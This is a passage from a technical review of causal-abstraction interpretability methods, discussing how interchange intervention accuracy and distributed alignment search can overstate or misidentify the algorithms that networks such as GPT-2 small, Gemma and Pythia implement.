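Addition is much less exposed to the problem. An inert subspace for X passes only if base and source have the same X, so its IIA is about 10 percent. At λ = 1 it can explain 100 of the 1,000 inputs, such as those where X = 1. An inert subspace for a pairwise sum can also explain 100, such as those where X + Y = 11. These shares add up when a combination includes many models. Six inert subspaces, one for each non-trivial model, can together explain the 488 inputs that meet at least one of the conditions X = 1, Y = 1, Z = 1, X + Y = 12, Y + Z = 12 and X + Z = 12. A perfect score on 40 percent of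 the sums would therefore be impressive for a single model, but the full combination could reach it with inert subspaces alone.

### Controls in related work

Earlier studies by the same group controlled for this, for example by comparing results with random effects and requiring an impactful pair. In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues also calculated success rates across BERT's layers from swaps that involve a change in the answer. They also ran the analysis on a BERT model without fine-tuning, to see how much of the match would appear in a network that had never learned the task.

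*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt, uses a stricter design. It tests only pairs of inputs for which the hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the answer, so a subspace with no effect on the answer scores zero.

Learned subspaces can also have too large an effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared them with an untrained swap that copies the whole internal state at the same place. In one example, a small language model judges a movie review, and they measured how far a swap shifts the model's preference from "great" to "terrible". A single direction found by DAS shifted it about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding it for a larger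 one. They conclude that a larger learned effect alone is not stronger evidence that a subspace carries a concept. IIA can hide such an excess because it records only which answer wins, not by how much.

The published results for the Boolean task lack a control for inert subspaces. The results are not necessarily artefacts, and the control would be easy to add. Pîslar and colleagues have already run every swap for their evaluation graphs, so they could count the swaps in each cell that should change the answer and report the success rate for those separately.

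### How far do the results reach?

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and dates from early 2019, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Pîslar and colleagues describe their two tasks as deliberately simple "proofs of concept", meant to prepare for more complex networks and real-world tasks. Their results for combined models come from one layer per task, so they do not show whether an input moves from one model's cell to another's between layers. Other studies have since run related tests on larger models.

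Both tasks have few enough inputs that the experimenters could test every pair, so the coverage figures have no sampling error. But a task with 10,000 inputs would need about 100 million swaps for each model at each layer, and for ordinary text researchers can test only a sample.

Small tasks also make it easier for DAS to find an alignment. On the Boolean task, DAS trained on 4,096 base–source examples, the number of ordered pairs of the task's 64 expressions. The evaluation graphs scored the subspaces on the same 64 expressions, so the results do not show whether an alignment would hold for expressions DAS had not seen. A 256-dimensional subspace can also contain all the directions (at most 63) along which the expressions differ, so the limit on its size hardly restricts what DAS can find.

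The separate searches may also have reduced the combinations' coverage. A new search that uses only the inputs in a model's cell, instead of the full range, might find a subspace that fits them better, and the same models could explain more inputs than in the published figures. The new search would also need inputs held back for testing, since a cell on the Boolean task has only a few dozen inputs.

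## What do later studies say about claims that a network runs one algorithm?

Suppose that "X + Y" correctly predicts 70 percent of the swaps at a middle layer of GPT-2 small. At least four different situations inside the network could produce this score:

- The network computes X + Y for some inputs and something else for others.
- It uses several quantities on every input. One part of its activity might carry X + Y while another part still carries X and Y separately, with both influencing the answer. A swap then succeeds only if the copied part outweighs the rest.
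- The hypothesis lacks a variable. For example, the network might handle the tens and the units of the sum separately.
- The alignment is poor, so the subspace that DAS found carries X + Y only in part, or mixed with other information.

Pîslar and colleagues infer that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, but their data do not rule out the other three explanations. The search can find cells in all four situations, so finding them does not show which explanation is correct. Researchers have since found cases of several mechanisms acting at once, of a missing variable and of a poor alignment in other networks.

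### Three mechanisms on the same input

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how language models look up facts stated in a prompt. They say they follow Pîslar and colleagues in combining several causal models into one.

In the base prompt of their main example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. At a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, the experimenters copy the activity at the last token from the source prompt to the base prompt. The model's new answer depends on what information that activity holds.

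| Mechanism | What the copied activity holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second clause" | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

Without any effect from the swap, the answer would still be tea.

Some questions require the reflexive mechanism, even though it seems roundabout. A language model reads from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" the activity at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea". To answer who loves tea, the model therefore cannot search for a name with "tea" attached to it, and must first get a pointer to "Tim" in some other way.

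In the example, copying a pointer to "pie" has the same result as copying the finished answer "pie". To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the base prompt. Copying activity from the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it from the next layer did. So the activity at the usual layer held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base prompt.

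Earlier studies had explained this kind of lookup by position alone, with good evidence for lists of two or three clauses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that with 20 clauses, position determines the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounts for about 20 percent of the answers, and many of the others come from neighboring clauses. They found the same pattern in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

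They then wrote down a causal model in which all three mechanisms contribute to the score of each possible answer:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_R]$$

Y_i is the score for the answer in clause i. The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select clauses i_P, i_L and i_R (2, 1 and 3 in the example). The positional term is a bell curve around i_P, so it also raises the scores of nearby clauses, and its width σ depends on the position. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single clause. A fitting procedure learns the weights and the width from data.

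For gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. They averaged the model's predictions for each combination and compared the averages with the formula, where a score of 1 means identical distributions. The mixture scored 0.95. The positional account alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for a uniform guess over all 20 clauses, because it puts all the probability on one clause and near misses don't count. Blurring the positional signal raises its score to about 0.76 without the other mechanisms. More than half of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 therefore comes from a more realistic version of the old hypothesis.

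This mixture adds three signals together within a single input, whereas the combined models of Pîslar and colleagues use one model for each input. The fit alone does not prove that the signals add up within an input, since an average over 150 swaps would look similar if some prompts relied on position and others on the name. The interaction between the signals is better evidence. The lexical signal is stronger when it points to a clause near the positional signal's clause, and weaker when it points to one near the reflexive signal's clause.

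The balance also changes with the length of the prompt. Inserting filler sentences between the clauses weakened the lexical signal. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

### What a division of the inputs can reveal

Li and colleagues tested the positional hypothesis by itself on a similar task, using the same Gemma model and lists of ten clauses. They used only prompts that the model answers correctly, so that a swap could not fail because the model had failed at the task. In their graph of 512 prompts, 24 percent of pairs passed the swaps in both directions. The search still found a group of prompts in which almost all pairs passed, mostly questions about the first three clauses or the last one.

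They then trained classifiers to predict which new prompts belong to this group. The cells of Pîslar and colleagues lack such a membership rule. A rule based only on the clause's position selected prompts with an IIA of 90 percent, and 81 percent of pairs passed in both directions. A second classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It raised these figures to 98 and 97 percent, respectively.

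The results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the positional signal is present throughout the list but is too blurred in the middle to decide the answer. So even a clean, predictable division of the inputs, like this one, is not enough to show that a network uses one algorithm for some inputs and a different one for the rest.

In a logic task, a similar division showed that a hypothesis was missing a variable. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute (A ∧ B) ∨ C, where A and B each mean that two particular tokens differ, and C means that two others are the same. The formula (A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C) always gives the same answer, so the network could have learned either one. They deliberately started with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. At one token in layer 7, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78.

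When they grouped the inputs, A ∧ B was false for nearly all of those in the well-explained group. For these inputs the answer is simply C, which suggests that the location holds C and not the final answer. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, supports this. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, a location that holds only C gives the predicted output in two cases:

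1. C is true on the source, which happens half the time. Both the prediction and the network's output are then "true".
2. C is false on the source, and A ∧ B has the same value on base and source. Since A ∧ B is true a quarter of the time, the values agree with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8.

The expected IIA is ½ + ½ × 5/8, or about 0.81, close to the score they found.

The remaining inputs, for which A ∧ B is true, also had a high IIA among themselves. This is weak evidence, because the answer is "true" for all of them and swapping C cannot change it. The failures between the two groups were more useful, because they suggested that A ∧ B was the missing variable. Li and colleagues added it to the hypothesis and found a near-perfect alignment for it at a later token. An earlier, partial alignment for A ∧ B had led them to A in the same way. They concluded that the network computes (A ∧ B)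 ∨ C and not the equivalent formula. This one algorithm covers all the inputs, although the first partial score had split them into two groups.

Li and colleagues' study of cities and languages in Llama-3.1-8B is a case of poor alignment. They trained the subspace to change the model's answer about a city's language without changing its answers about the country, continent or time zone. The IIA was 14.3 percent over all test swaps but about 98 percent within the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups. They attribute the failure to this training, which separated language from the other attributes only by collapsing it into a few clusters. The high scores within the groups are not evidence that Llama has one algorithm for English and another for Spanish.

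The jump from 14.3 to 98 percent also shows how much a score depends on the choice of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and provides confidence intervals for it. In one test, a compressed version of a digit-recognition network kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. Its IIA was 0.984 when each of these units had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but 0.559 when the chance was 50 percent. A narrow confidence interval means that the IIA is estimated precisely, but as Asiaee notes, it does not establish that the abstraction captures the causal structure.

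### Can a perfect score identify the algorithm?

A perfect score, like a partial one, can have several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. The researchers chose two candidate algorithms and tried every way of matching their intermediate variables with groups of neurons. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, and together they had 159 perfect alignments, not counting redundant ones.

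They also tried the opposite approach, first looking for parts of the network that can do the whole task alone and then interpreting them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

The ambiguity increased with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network has less spare capacity.

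XOR is an extreme case because, apart from noise, it has only four inputs. That leaves 16 base–source pairs and two possible answers for telling the algorithms apart. The addition task has a million pairs, and its hypotheses often predict different sums. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why. Their result also affects how to read a cell in a combined model, because the search gives each input to a single model even though another might have explained it equally well.

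IIA can also miss errors because it checks only the output. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built six pairs of explanations, each with one valid and one deliberately flawed. IIA detected the flaw in only two pairs. In two of the six pairs, only measures that also disturbed the parts of the system deemed irrelevant in the explanation succeeded. The researchers propose Causal Abstraction Error, a measure that includes this extra test. In the addition experiment, a swap changes only a small part of the layer's activity, and IIA does not test whether the rest plays its hypothesized role.

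### Which alignments should count?

DAS searches only for linear subspaces, while the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated alignments. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
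2. Each layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At each layer, some setting of the activity produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

If every input produces different activity in the network, an unrestricted alignment can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activity, compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and set the activity to a pattern that leads to the required output. The alignment then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

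They also tested for the problem in Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer there is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a neural network as the alignment, the researchers reached 100 percent IIA even on untrained models with random weights. These models do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them, but the problem still occurs.

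The theorem does not cover DAS's linear alignments. In the Pythia experiments, the score with linear alignments rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The partial and perfect scores of Pîslar and colleagues may therefore still be meaningful. However, Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that IIA with a linear alignment exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear alignment can learn some of the task itself. They also point to evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear search could miss those.

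Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. In their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted alignments. They are willing to call it implementation even when the alignment is very complicated, because the alignment still lets an experimenter control the network as the algorithm predicts. But a true claim of implementation may explain very little. They argue that the right class of alignments depends on the purpose of the explanation, which is usually to predict how the system will behave on new inputs or after further training.

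Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child uses a general algorithm for comparing pairs, the same algorithm should work when arrows replace the faces. An alignment that fits only the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues think linear alignments may be a good choice for neural networks because these are closer to how the networks use information, but they expect some cases to need other kinds.

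An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the emphasis on new inputs. Their non-linear alignment had a low IIA when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. But Geiger and colleagues overstate the result when they write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the alignments that the theorem guarantees. This was true of one algorithm in a different task, where IIA stayed around 50 percent, but not of the experiments with Pythia.

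Geiger and colleagues also offer an alternative to adding more models when a simple algorithm has exceptions. Strictly speaking, a network with exceptions implements a more complicated algorithm that includes them. The simple algorithm may still be the better explanation if the exceptions are mistakes, as when a network answers incorrectly because it registers two different shapes as the same. This defense is harder to apply to the addition task. GPT-2 small gets every sum right, so the exceptions to "X + Y" appear only when an experimenter swaps its activity, and its ordinary answers give no reason to consider the exceptions mistakes.
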